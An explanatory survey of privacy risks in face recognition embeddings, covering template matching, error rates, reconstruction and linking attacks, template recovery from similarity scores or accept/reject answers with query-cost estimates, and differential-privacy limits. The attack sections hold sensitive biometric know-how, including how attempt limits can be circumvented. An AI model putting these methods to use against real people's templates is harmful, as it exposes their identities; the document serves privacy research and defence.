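# Privacy risks of learned image representations in face recognition, and the protections proposed

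## How a face becomes a list of numbers, and what can go wrong with it

Face recognition software checks whether two images show the same person, or finds a person's image in a collection. Current software uses a trained network, called a feature extractor, to convert each photograph of a face into a fixed-length list of numbers. It then compares these lists, which are called embeddings. Two photographs should give similar embeddings if they show the same person and dissimilar ones if they don't.

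Researchers represented faces as lists of numbers before they used neural networks to do it. In the 1960s, Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at Panoramic Research had people mark facial landmarks on photographs by hand, and a computer then compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. In 2014, researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network on 800 to 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people. Over the next decade, according to the US National Academies' review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), suppliers largely replaced their hand-designed measurements with networks of this kind.

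Companies also compute embeddings with general-purpose image models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on broad collections of images and not designed to recognise faces. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that want to catch duplicate or doctored identity documents, or photographs with suspiciously similar backgrounds, but cannot use face recognition because of privacy law or their own policies. Many of those images contain faces, so privacy is a concern for general-purpose models as well as face recognition models, though the risk may differ.

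### From photograph to template

Suppose a bank's customer takes a picture with a phone to enrol in a face recognition system. The National Academies divide the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face, turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it. A phone picture may measure 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, but the crop that enters the feature extractor is often 112 by 112, too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses that size for its face recognition model, on which much later work builds, and first aligns each face by five points (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth).

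The feature extractor then passes the cropped image through many layers. Each layer computes weighted combinations of the previous layer's values and applies a non-linear function, and the intermediate results look less and less like a face. ArcFace outputs 512 numbers. Nobody assigns them individual meanings, such as eye colour or nose length.

The system stores this list, usually with a name or an account number, as the customer's template. The gallery is the set of all stored templates. Templates are small. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), which reports tests of commercial algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found sizes from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes. The most accurate algorithm of 2018 used about 1,600 bytes. At that size, the templates of 12 million people take up roughly 19 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

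When the customer next appears, the software embeds the new photograph and hands both lists to the comparator. The usual measure is cosine similarity. Treat each list as an arrow from a common origin, and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

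In a simplified example with three numbers instead of 512, the stored template is (3, 4, 0), the customer's new photograph is (4, 3, 0) and a stranger's photograph is (0, 3, 4). Each arrow has length 5. The score between the template and the new photograph is (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The score between the template and the stranger's photograph is (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48, an angle of about 61 degrees. An operator that accepts any score above 0.7 would admit the customer and reject the stranger.

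Photographs of real faces group less neatly, but they still group by person. Deng and colleagues tested a version of ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. On average, a photograph lay 28 degrees from the centre of the same person's photographs, and that centre lay about 67 degrees from the nearest other person's centre.

### What the training rewards

Developers need photographs labelled by person to train a face recognition model. One of the ArcFace training sets has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each person is assigned a direction in the embedding space, called a centre. Training adjusts the centres and the network together to bring each photograph's embedding nearer to its own person's centre than to anyone else's.

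Done plainly, this leaves people only just separable, which is good enough for the faces in the training set and too thin a gap for new ones. ArcFace makes the exercise harder on purpose. Before scoring a photograph, the training procedure adds a fixed angle, the margin, to the angle between that photograph and its own centre. The quantity to minimise, for one photograph, is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

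where θ_y is the angle to the right person's centre, the θ_j are the angles to everyone else's, m is the margin and s is a scaling constant. Deng and colleagues set m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and s to 64. A photograph 60 degrees from its own centre then scores as if it were about 89 degrees away, and its cosine drops from 0.50 to 0.02. The only way to bring L down is to pull the photograph much closer to its centre than it would need to be merely to beat the rivals.

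After training, the developers discard the centres and keep the feature extractor. The extractor works on people who were never in the training set, as the product requires, so staying out of the training data does not protect anyone from recognition.

CLIP was trained differently. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images from the web, each with its accompanying text. They trained an image network and a text network together, in batches of 32,768 pairs, to raise the cosine similarity of each image with its own text and lower it for the batch's mismatched combinations, of which there are about a billion. This training pushes the representations of two photographs of one person together only if their texts say the same thing about both, which sometimes happens. The search terms for collecting the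 pairs included the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, and presumably many of those are the names of famous people.

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) trains an image model without text or labels. It gives different crops of the same image to two networks, a "student" and a "teacher", and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. The method also hides patches of the image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them. The outputs for two crops of one photograph therefore end up close together, but the training does not explicitly bring together the outputs for two photographs of one person taken on different days. The training set had 142 million images, drawn from curated collections and from a web crawl in which the researchers had blurred identifiable faces.

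CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings may still contain identity information. A face is part of what a picture shows, so a network that captures pictures well may capture the face too. The training gives reason to expect far less identity information than in ArcFace embeddings, but how much less has to be measured. George and colleagues found weak matching at strict settings, with CLIP leaking the most identity information of the models they tried.

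### Thresholds, error rates and the size of the gallery

A comparator can be used for verification or identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a face belongs to the person whose template the system holds. Identification is a one-to-many comparison that looks for the person in a gallery and may find no match. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives unlocking a phone as an example of verification and investigative searches as a typical use of identification.

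Since no two photographs of a face are identical, the operator has to choose a threshold score above which the software declares a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The true match rate (TMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it accepts. A higher threshold lowers both, so a TMR is informative only alongside the FMR at which testers measured it. ArcFace, for instance, reached a TMR of 95.6% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 on IJB-C, a test set of still images and video frames taken in uncontrolled conditions.

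According to George and colleagues, deployed systems aim for an FMR between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. NIST's continuing verification test, which now includes more than 350 algorithms, uses 1 in a million by default. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that at this setting, one entrant from around the middle of the field missed 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photographs, a TMR of 98.9%. Research papers often use a higher FMR. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) gives TMR at an FMR of 1 in 100, which is adequate for comparing models but doesn't show how well they would work in a search across a city's population.

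The reason is arithmetic. If a search compares one face with every template in the gallery, then

expected false matches = number of people in the gallery × FMR.

Searching a database of a million people at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 false matches. Even if the right person is enrolled and the software finds them, the operator sees about 101 candidates, one of whom is correct. The same search would produce about one false match at an FMR of 1 in a million, and about 10,000 at a lenient 1 in 100.

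These figures are averages over everybody, so they hide variation between people. Twins, siblings and look-alikes produce false matches far more often than random pairs do. Error rates can also differ between demographic groups, so a search for one person may return far more strangers than a search for another.

The best identification software has a false match rate (FMR) far below 1 in a million. NIST searched a gallery of 12 million people, with 26.1 million mugshots, for people who were not in it. The leading algorithms of 2018 could limit false alarms to about one search in 400 before misses rose steeply. By NIST's calculation, that corresponds to an FMR of roughly 1 in 10 billion, although the figure makes sense only for software that searches by separate one-to-one comparisons. Stricter thresholds cause more misses. When false alarms were limited to one search in 1,000, the most accurate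 algorithm failed to report 7.9% of the people who were in the gallery, whereas algorithms of the same generation with no threshold ranked the right person first in all but a few searches per thousand.

That last method is common in police investigations. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which tests face search software, lists two settings for a search: the face-match threshold and the number of top matches to return (NPL, 2025). An investigator who sets the threshold to zero and asks for 50 candidates will always get 50, even if the person in the photograph is not in the gallery. Avoiding a false match then depends entirely on the person who reviews the list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented US wrongful arrests tied to misidentification as of March 2026. One of those arrested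 was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

### Five harms, and who could cause them

False matches harm the people who are misidentified, but most of the privacy risk comes from what the software, or someone holding its data, can correctly infer. That depends on what each party has. The operator has the templates, the model and usually the names. A thief has a copy of the database and perhaps nothing else. An outsider with query access can submit photographs and receive matches or embeddings. Anyone can get a public model, since trained versions of ArcFace, CLIP and DINOv2 have been released.

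Identification, as a harm, means naming someone who did not expect it. An operator can do this by design, and so can a user of a search service. The National Academies mention at least one website where anyone can search a large gallery of faces collected from the web without explicit consent. A thief with named templates needs a model that produces compatible embeddings to identify people. Someone with only a public face recognition model can build a gallery from named photographs.

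Face templates can link a person's records without a name. If a gym and a pharmacy both keep templates from the same model, anyone who holds both databases can pick out the customers they share. A single operator can also link a person's records over time, and the National Academies warn that these matches can build up into a dossier of the person's activities and associations. Rubab and colleagues argue that using different models, which place faces in different coordinates, is only a weak obstacle to linking two databases, because an attacker with sample images and their embeddings from both systems could estimate a linear map, a single matrix that converts one model's embeddings into the other's coordinates.

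Attribute inference is the prediction of traits such as age, sex or ethnicity from an embedding. The attacker trains a small classifier on embeddings of people whose traits are known, then runs it on the other embeddings. An operator can do this, and so can someone who steals the database. It is easiest for the thief if the embeddings came from a public model, because the thief can use that model to generate any number of training examples. Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016), in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, suggested in passing that a classifier for gender and nationality could help choose a starting picture for a different attack.

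The other attack was reconstruction, which means producing a face image from the embedding alone. Zhmoginov and Sandler worked with FaceNet, a Google model that turns each face into 128 numbers. They began with a generic face and changed its pixels over hundreds or thousands of steps until FaceNet's output came close to the target embedding, with added penalties to keep the image smooth and face-like. The reconstructed faces of famous people were recognisable. This method needs access to the network's internals. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (Wenger, Falzon and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker without that access, who has only a leaked embedding with no name attached and the ability to query the model that made it. This attacker can train a second network to turn embeddings back into faces, then submit the reconstructed face to a commercial recognition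 service to try to identify the person.

Identity inference targets a model's training data rather than a database of templates. The attacker tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on photographs of a particular person. To attempt this, the attacker needs only a few pictures of the person and either query access to the model or a public copy of it.

### Deleting the photograph and keeping the embedding

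Wenger and colleagues report that several face recognition companies have stated on their websites that face embeddings are only numbers and would reveal nothing sensitive if hackers stole them. If that were true, an operator could protect people's privacy simply by deleting the photographs and keeping only the embeddings.

Deletion does remove something. The background goes, and the clothes, the other people in the frame and any detail too fine for the crop. But the comparator never used the photograph. An operator who keeps the embeddings of a face recognition model can go on identifying people and linking their records exactly as before, and attribute inference and reconstruction also start from the embedding. (Identity inference is untouched either way, since the trained model remains.)

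A face template cannot be hashed the way a password can. A careful website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that changes completely if one letter changes, so it is good for checking an exact match and very little else. Two photographs of one person always differ a little, so a face recognition system needs similar faces to give similar numbers. This lets an attacker tell whether each guess is closer than the last, and so rebuild a face step by step. The National Academies describe templates as "generally reversible", meaning that someone can, with some difficulty, recover something with some resemblance to the original, and say that operators must protect them from disclosure. Wenger and colleagues go further and want embeddings recognised as personally identifiable information. A leak is also harder to remedy because people can change their passwords but not their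 faces.

Commercial templates are in proprietary formats, which NIST calls opaque, so a thief without the right model can't interpret the numbers in a stolen file. This offers little protection if the company built on a public model, if the thief can also send queries to the system, or if a linear map can convert the stolen embeddings into those of a model the thief does have.

The argument is weaker for embeddings from CLIP or DINOv2, because it relies on the numbers identifying a particular face, and whether they do so for those models is disputed.

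Deleting photographs can even work against the people in them. A reviewer who doubts a match wants high-resolution pictures, because a mole that is visible in one and missing from the other may clear a suspect. The reviewer can't check for a mole in a list of 512 numbers. Operators also have a reason to keep the photographs. There is no standard template, so a company that deletes its photographs and later changes supplier may have to photograph everybody again.

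## What the mathematics of matching implies for privacy

Some privacy risks come from the mathematics of matching, regardless of which network produced the embeddings. A face recognition system works only if it can tell one person's template from another's, and anyone else who can make the same comparison can use it for other purposes.

### Naming a template without rebuilding the face

A thief who steals a template with no name attached may be able to identify its owner without reconstructing the enrolled photograph. If the thief knows which model produced the template, they can run the same model on a collection of named photographs, such as staff portraits or social media profiles, and compare each result with the stolen template. A photograph that scores far above the rest probably shows the template's owner. A company's customers could therefore be identified even if the company proved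 that nobody can turn its templates back into pictures.

Password thieves who can't reverse a hash can still hash a long list of likely passwords and look for a match. The same search works on a transformed face template if the attacker can apply the transformation to other faces. Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploit the Leak*, describe an attacker who holds a leaked, obfuscated database and uses the public transformation to test candidates one by one. Encryption under a secret key stops a thief who lacks the key, but not the people who run the matcher. Simoens, Bringer and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Biometric Authentication Protocols in the Blackbox Model*, point out that an authentication server and a database that collude can search every template, even in a system built only for verification.

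*BioBind* (2026) lists the three properties that the ISO/IEC 24745 standard requires of stored templates: irreversibility (nobody can recover the original), unlinkability (nobody can connect one person's templates across systems) and renewability (the operator can replace a leaked template). Security claims often emphasize irreversibility, but an irreversible template can still be searchable.

The argument assumes that the attacker has a named photograph of the person and the right model or a compatible one. It also assumes that false matches don't greatly outnumber the true one. This last assumption is open to a serious objection, because the number of false matches grows with the size of the gallery, as *BioBind* also notes. A search of a million people at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 false matches, so a match is weak evidence of who the person is.

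A stolen template is harder to match to the right person in a large gallery than in a short list of candidates. The record that held the template may also reveal the person's city or employer, which shortens the list. If a thief knows that the person works at a firm with 200 employees, a search of those employees at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce an average of 0.02 false matches, so a match is very likely to be right. Templates from general-purpose image models are harder to identify in a large search, because a model that recognises few same-person pairs at a strict threshold will usually miss the person. Even so, a weak matcher may be enough to pick one person out of 20.

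### Similarity scores are equations

An attacker who has never seen a template can sometimes work it out from the matcher's similarity scores. For example, a template with only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), has length 1. If the query also has length 1, their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The query (1, 0) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and the query (0, 1) scores 0.8, so the two scores give the attacker both entries of the template.

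Queries along the axes make the answer easy to read off, but any two queries in different directions would do. Each score c for a known query q gives one linear equation in the unknown template f:

$$f_1q_1+f_2q_2+\dots+f_dq_d=c$$

Recovering a template of d numbers requires d independent equations, so 512 independent scores determine an ArcFace template. Some systems use squared Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, which adds the squares of the unknowns to each equation. These squares are the same in every equation, so the attacker can cancel them by making one extra query and subtracting its equation from the others.

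Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, tried to reconstruct templates from systems that use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare templates without decrypting them. With 513 attempts, every template they recovered was close enough to the original to pass authentication. The attack worked without breaking the encryption because these systems decrypt the score at the end and release it.

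An attacker often needs fewer equations. In the small example, the first score of 0.6 leaves only two templates of length 1, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Face embeddings also occupy a limited part of the space, so the attacker learns much more from queries in some directions than in others. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (October 2026) reported in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* that about 50 scores were enough if the queries followed the directions in which face embeddings vary most.

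Many systems accept only photographs, not lists of numbers. This restriction gives little protection if the system returns scores, because an attacker with the same model can compute the embedding of each submitted photograph and so still knows the equation. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* (2025) used computer-generated faces. With 400 exact scores, the recovered templates passed as often as the originals did, even at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. For a typical person at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, 50 scores were enough. Some encrypted systems round their numbers, which forces the attacker to collect more scores but does not prevent the attack. At the strictest setting, rounding cut the success rate with 400 scores to about 70%, but with 4,000 scores it rose to about 91%.

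Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, attacked three commercial services without knowing their models. With 100 photographs per target, they produced faces that Amazon's comparison service accepted more than 20% of the time. Services like this often return a confidence score instead of a cosine, but according to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), attackers can convert the score into a cosine.

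The obvious remedy is to keep the score secret and return only "accept" or "reject". Newer encrypted systems do this.

### Accept/reject answers locate the template too

The template (0.6, 0.8) points 53.1 degrees above the horizontal. If the threshold is a cosine of 0.7, the matcher accepts any vector within 45.6 degrees of the template, or between 7.6 and 98.7 degrees. Someone who finds those two edges can calculate the template's direction from their midpoint, 53.1 degrees, without seeing a score.

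In three dimensions, the accepted arrows fill a cone around the template, and the same is true in 512 dimensions. In their October paper, Rahimi and colleagues recover the template, which is the cone's axis, from points on the cone's surface. The score at each surface point q equals the threshold T, so each point gives a linear equation like the ones above, with T in place of the withheld score. The equations from 512 independent points determine the template.

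The cost has two parts. The attacker first needs one vector that the matcher accepts. Strangers' faces pass at the FMR, so finding one takes 1/FMR attempts on average. The attacker also has to locate the surface points. Somewhere between an accepted vector and a rejected one lies a point on the surface, and each query halfway between them halves the remaining gap. Twenty halvings shrink the gap about a millionfold. With P halvings for each of d points, the expected total is

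$$\frac{1}{\text{FMR}}+P\,d=10{,}000+20\times512=20{,}240$$

for an FMR of 1 in 10,000. An accept/reject answer carries at most one bit of information, which seems very little, but the bits add up. Writing down 512 numbers to 20 binary digits each takes 10,240 bits, exactly the number of answers that the halving uses.

Rahimi and colleagues tested the method on ArcFace and FaceNet. The error was below 1% of the system's threshold for 97.6% to 100% of the people they targeted, depending on the setting. They ran these tests at false match rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so the figure of 20,240 comes from the formula, not from a test.

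They also reduced the cost with a prior, meaning built-in knowledge of what face embeddings look like. Most lists of 512 numbers don't correspond to any face. The researchers used a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures from random noise, and steered it towards faces whose embeddings fitted the equations collected so far. This brought roughly 10,000 queries down to roughly 2,000. The prior replaces surface points, though, and does nothing to shorten the search for a first accepted vector. At stricter settings that search dominates:

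| FMR | Average attempts to find a first accepted vector | Total without the prior | Approximate total with the prior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,340 | 2,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,240 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,240 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,240 | 1,002,000 |

An attacker who already has a good photograph of the person can skip the first search, but has less to gain because they already know what the person looks like.

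The 2025 paper by Rahimi and colleagues contains an earlier version of the result. It covers only squared Euclidean distance, where the accepted region is a ball centred on the template. The attack took 10,360 attempts on average at an FMR of 1 in 100 and 11,260 at 1 in 1,000. The October paper extends the geometry to cosine similarity and adds the prior.

In both papers, Rahimi and colleagues call the accept/reject attack the first of its kind, which is too strong. Simoens and colleagues described a "center search" in 2011 for templates made of bits. It starts from an accepted sample, moves it to the edge of the accepted region, then finds which bits are wrong by watching when the answer changes. For n bits and a threshold of t wrong bits, it needs at most about n + 2t queries. In *On the Leakage of Information in Biometric Authentication*, Pagnin, Dimitrakakis and Abidin proved that such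 searches work for any template whose entries take a fixed set of whole-number values, even if the operator stores it encrypted. They also proved that the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the template's length. Rahimi and colleagues are new in applying the idea to the continuous embeddings that current face recognition models produce.

An attacker needs far fewer queries to recover a template if the matcher leaks more than a yes or no. Durbet and colleagues consider templates of n entries, each with q possible values. If the attacker always sees the distance to the template, the attack takes on the order of nq queries. If the attacker sees which entries are wrong, it takes about q queries, and if the size of each error also leaks, it takes only one.

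### What limits on attempts and input checks change

The accept/reject attack requires thousands of attempts against one person's template and a matcher that accepts any list of numbers. The second requirement matters more here than in the attack that uses scores, because a point halfway between two embeddings is usually not the embedding of any photograph the attacker has. A system that takes only live pictures from a trusted camera therefore blocks the direct form of the attack. Rahimi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the sensor or has access to the model inside it.

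Limits on attempts also help. NIST's digital identity guidelines require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and allow five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect masks and printed photographs. After that, the system must delay each attempt by at least 30 seconds and disable biometric login after 50 or 100 consecutive failures. With 100 attempts at that FMR, an attacker has about a 1% chance of finding an accepted vector.

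A limit on consecutive failures is less effective once the attacker has that vector, because about half of the halving queries succeed and each success resets the count. The operator would also need to cap the total number of attempts or, as Rahimi and colleagues suggest, watch for queries that cluster around the threshold. NIST also recommends checking the integrity of the camera and its device to catch injected input, and making the comparison on the user's own device where possible. An outsider is unlikely to be able to carry out the attack against a login with all these defences.

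*Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* describes an attack by an insider, a service provider that enrols invented faces in a gallery held by a separate, encrypted database. Whenever a real customer asks for a search, the provider receives that customer's score against every invented face. One ordinary visit therefore gives the provider all the equations it needs to recover the customer's template, without breaking the protocol or triggering a limit on failed attempts. This version of the attack needs scores, so a system that keeps them encrypted and releases only the decision would stop it.

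### How much noise a working template can carry

As another defence, an operator could add random noise to each template before storing it, hoping that enough information about the face remains for matching but not for anything else. Differential privacy measures how much the noise hides, and it leads to a limit that applies however the noise is chosen.

Let M be the random procedure that turns a template into its noisy version. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two original templates x and x′ and any set S of possible results,

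$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so someone who sees the noisy template learns little about which original it came from. The definition has to hold for templates of two different people, because the aim is to hide whose face the operator stored.

Now take a fresh photograph of Alice, and let S be the set of noisy templates that the matcher would accept as a match for it. If x is Alice's template, the left-hand probability is the chance of a true match. If x′ is Bob's, the probability on the right is the chance of a false one. The inequality holds for every such photograph and every pair of people, so it also holds for the averages:

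$$\text{TMR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FMR},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TMR}}{\text{FMR}}$$

A system with a TMR of 90% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs an ε of at least ln 9,000, or about 9.1. With the same TMR at an FMR of 1 in a million, it needs at least 13.7. With ε = 1 and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the system could recognise at most about three in every 10,000 genuine customers.

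This interpretation of differential privacy is well established. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) credits Wasserman and Zhou with deriving limits on error rates from the definition, and shows that those limits also imply the definition. The looser version in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side. This hardly lowers the ε required here. Even with δ at 1 in 1,000, the system with a 90% TMR needs an ε of about 9.1.

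An ε of 9.1 is a weak guarantee. It allows a noisy template to multiply the odds that the face is Alice's rather than Bob's by up to 9,000. Suppose a template is equally likely to belong to any of 10,000 people. One look at it could raise the probability that it is Alice's from 0.01% to 47% without violating the guarantee. The search described earlier gives the same result, because among 10,000 people, a matcher with these error rates finds Alice 90% of the time and produces about one false match.

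ε describes the worst case, so a large ε does not by itself prove a large leak. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) discusses the gap between what the guarantee permits and what known attacks achieve. For a face template, however, the matcher is already a working attack. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026), which concerns networks of connections and not faces, explains that a test whose error rates break the inequality shows that the privacy loss is larger than the stated ε. A matcher with a 90% TMR at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 breaks the inequality for any ε below 9.1.

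A better objection is that the definition is too strict. It requires the noise to hide identity, which a face recognition system exists to establish. An operator might settle for hiding age or sex, or for protecting the template from everyone except the matcher. The bound does not rule out either goal, but it also does not show that noise with an ε of 9.1 would achieve either. In tests reported in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025), templates protected with differential privacy still leaked a substantial amount of information about personal traits.

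The operator could also add noise to the scores instead of the template. *ScoreShield* (2026) does this, and its results show that practical noise can reduce accuracy much more than the bound requires. With ε at 100, the TMR on IJB-B, a test set of faces in uncontrolled conditions, fell from 96.9% to 84.9% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and from 87.1% to 60.8% at an FMR of 1 in a million. This ε applies to released scores, so it is not directly comparable with the 9.1 for a stored template.

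The derivation is not specific to face recognition models. A firm that uses CLIP embeddings to catch duplicate identity documents faces the same inequality if the noise has to hide everything about an image, because spotting duplicates is also matching. If the noise only has to hide whose face appears, the conflict disappears in principle, since the firm can compare the rest of the document.

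## Experiments on general-purpose image models: matching faces, naming people and revealing training data

If a firm stores CLIP embeddings of its customers' photographs, a thief or a curious employee might use them to recognise people, even if the firm never intended to. Their success would depend on how well the embeddings separate one person from another, given that CLIP was not trained for face recognition. Anyone who has the photographs can use ArcFace instead, a face recognition model that is free to download and far more accurate. CLIP's ability to match faces therefore matters most when only the embeddings leak, or when a firm has promised not to use face recognition and needs to know whether its software could do it anyway.

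### Matching faces without face training

Working at Michigan State University, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested 41 publicly available models, as released by their developers, in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*. They used each model's image network to embed pairs of face photographs, half of which showed the same person, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. They reported the true match rate (TMR), which is the share of same-person pairs accepted, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, where 1 in 100 different-person pairs is wrongly accepted. A matcher that ignored the faces would accept 1% of same-person pairs at that setting.

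On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the collection of news photographs, a large version of OpenCLIP, which repeats CLIP's training method on public data, had the highest TMR at 96.8%. BLIP-2, another model trained on images paired with text, was within half a percentage point of that, and the largest version of CLIP reached 91.7%. The four sizes of DINOv2 reached only 25% to 31%, and SAM, a model that outlines objects in pictures, reached 5% to 6%.

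LFW is an easy test. Most of its photographs show the face from the front, and the two in a pair are seldom many years apart. Sony and colleagues also used AgeDB, which has photographs of 568 people at different ages, and there the TMR fell steeply as the gap widened:

| Years between the photographs | CLIP (large) | OpenCLIP (large) | BLIP-2 | DINOv2 (largest) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 64.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 14.0% |
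| 10 | 54.0% | 47.7% | 48.2% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 21.0% | 20.8% | 16.4% | 2.1% |

DINOv2 did barely better than chance at matching photos taken 30 years apart. Ageing is a much smaller obstacle for models trained on faces. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) reports that one face recognition model judged 98.3% of such pairs correctly. General-purpose models also had trouble with turned heads, and none scored above 43.3% on a version of LFW that pairs different poses, although CLIP matched 87.6% of frontal and profile pictures in a separate celebrity test.

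Text in the training data seems to help models match faces. DINOv2 and SAM were trained without captions, while CLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 were trained on images with text that sometimes names the person shown. But captions are not enough on their own. ALIGN, a Google model trained on more than a billion captioned web images, reached only 50.7% on LFW.

The same embeddings reveal traits far more reliably than identity. Sony and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and tested them on new people. With CLIP embeddings, a standard linear method identified a person's sex correctly more than 99% of the time and their ethnicity, out of four groups, about 95% of the time. With DINOv2 embeddings, which are poor for matching faces, accuracy was still 98% to 99% for sex and 87% to 91% for ethnicity. Always guessing the largest ethnic group would have been right 76% of the time. Showing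 that embeddings can't be used to identify anyone therefore doesn't show that they conceal traits.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on new data. Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space*, fine-tuned three general-purpose models on labelled faces, whole bodies and everyday objects together. The share of LFW pairs judged correctly rose from 96.85% to 99.12% for CLIP and from 85.40% to 97.02% for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. People score between 98.3% and 99.2% on this test.

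These percentages are the share of correct answers on equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, so random guessing scores 50%. Weak models therefore look better on this measure than they would on TMR at a strict threshold. The differences between models are also larger on harder pictures. On the version of LFW with varied poses, fine-tuning raised CLIP from 79.3% to 84.8% and DINOv3 from 62.7% to 76.7%, while a dedicated face model reached 93.2%.

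Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so it helps only someone who can run the new network on photographs. A thief who has only stored CLIP embeddings can't improve them by fine-tuning, and can at most train a matcher on them.

### An audit at a stricter threshold

George and colleagues tested how well such a matcher works. They built two datasets, CelebA-20 and VGGFace2-20, by taking 20 photographs of each person from the celebrity collections CelebA and VGGFace2. In each dataset, they used 320 people to train the attacker's matcher, 80 to choose its threshold and 80 to test it, with nobody in more than one group. The design imitates an attacker who practises on public photographs and then tries to match strangers.

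The matcher multiplies every embedding by a learned matrix, which should emphasise whatever distinguishes people, and then computes the cosine similarity. George and colleagues trained it on 1, 4 or 16 photographs of each training person and aimed for an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Besides CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, they tested SSCD, a model that detects copies of images. For comparison, they added two face recognition models, ArcFace and AdaFace. The table gives the TMR for 1, 4 and 16 training photographs:

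| Model | CelebA-20 | VGGFace2-20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 16.4 / 19.7 / 19.8% | 3.5 / 10.0 / 14.1% |
| DINOv2 | 4.5 / 5.5 / 5.7% | 5.0 / 1.5 / 1.6% |
| DINOv3 | 4.5 / 6.7 / 6.8% | 9.6 / 3.1 / 5.6% |
| SSCD | 6.6 / 8.4 / 9.8% | 1.2 / 1.6 / 4.5% |
| ArcFace | 93.7 / 94.0 / 94.0% | 70.7 / 80.1 / 79.6% |
| AdaFace | 93.6 / 94.0 / 94.2% | 31.5 / 65.4 / 66.1% |

When they replaced the matrix with a small neural network, CLIP's TMR rose to 18–27% on CelebA-20 but dropped to 1–2.4% on VGGFace2-20. Attempts to rebuild faces from the general-purpose embeddings mostly failed. The paper proposes a projection that would remove much of the remaining identity information.

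The figures are less precise than they appear. The CelebA-20 test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match gives an FMR of 1.6 in 10,000. Even a matcher that made no false matches in 6,400 independent comparisons could have a true FMR of nearly 5 in 10,000. VGGFace2-20 had about 16,000 such pairs, just enough for the target to correspond to one or two false matches. In a second table, George and colleagues give CLIP's rate on CelebA-20 with 16 photographs as 7.3% instead of 19.8%, without explaining the difference.

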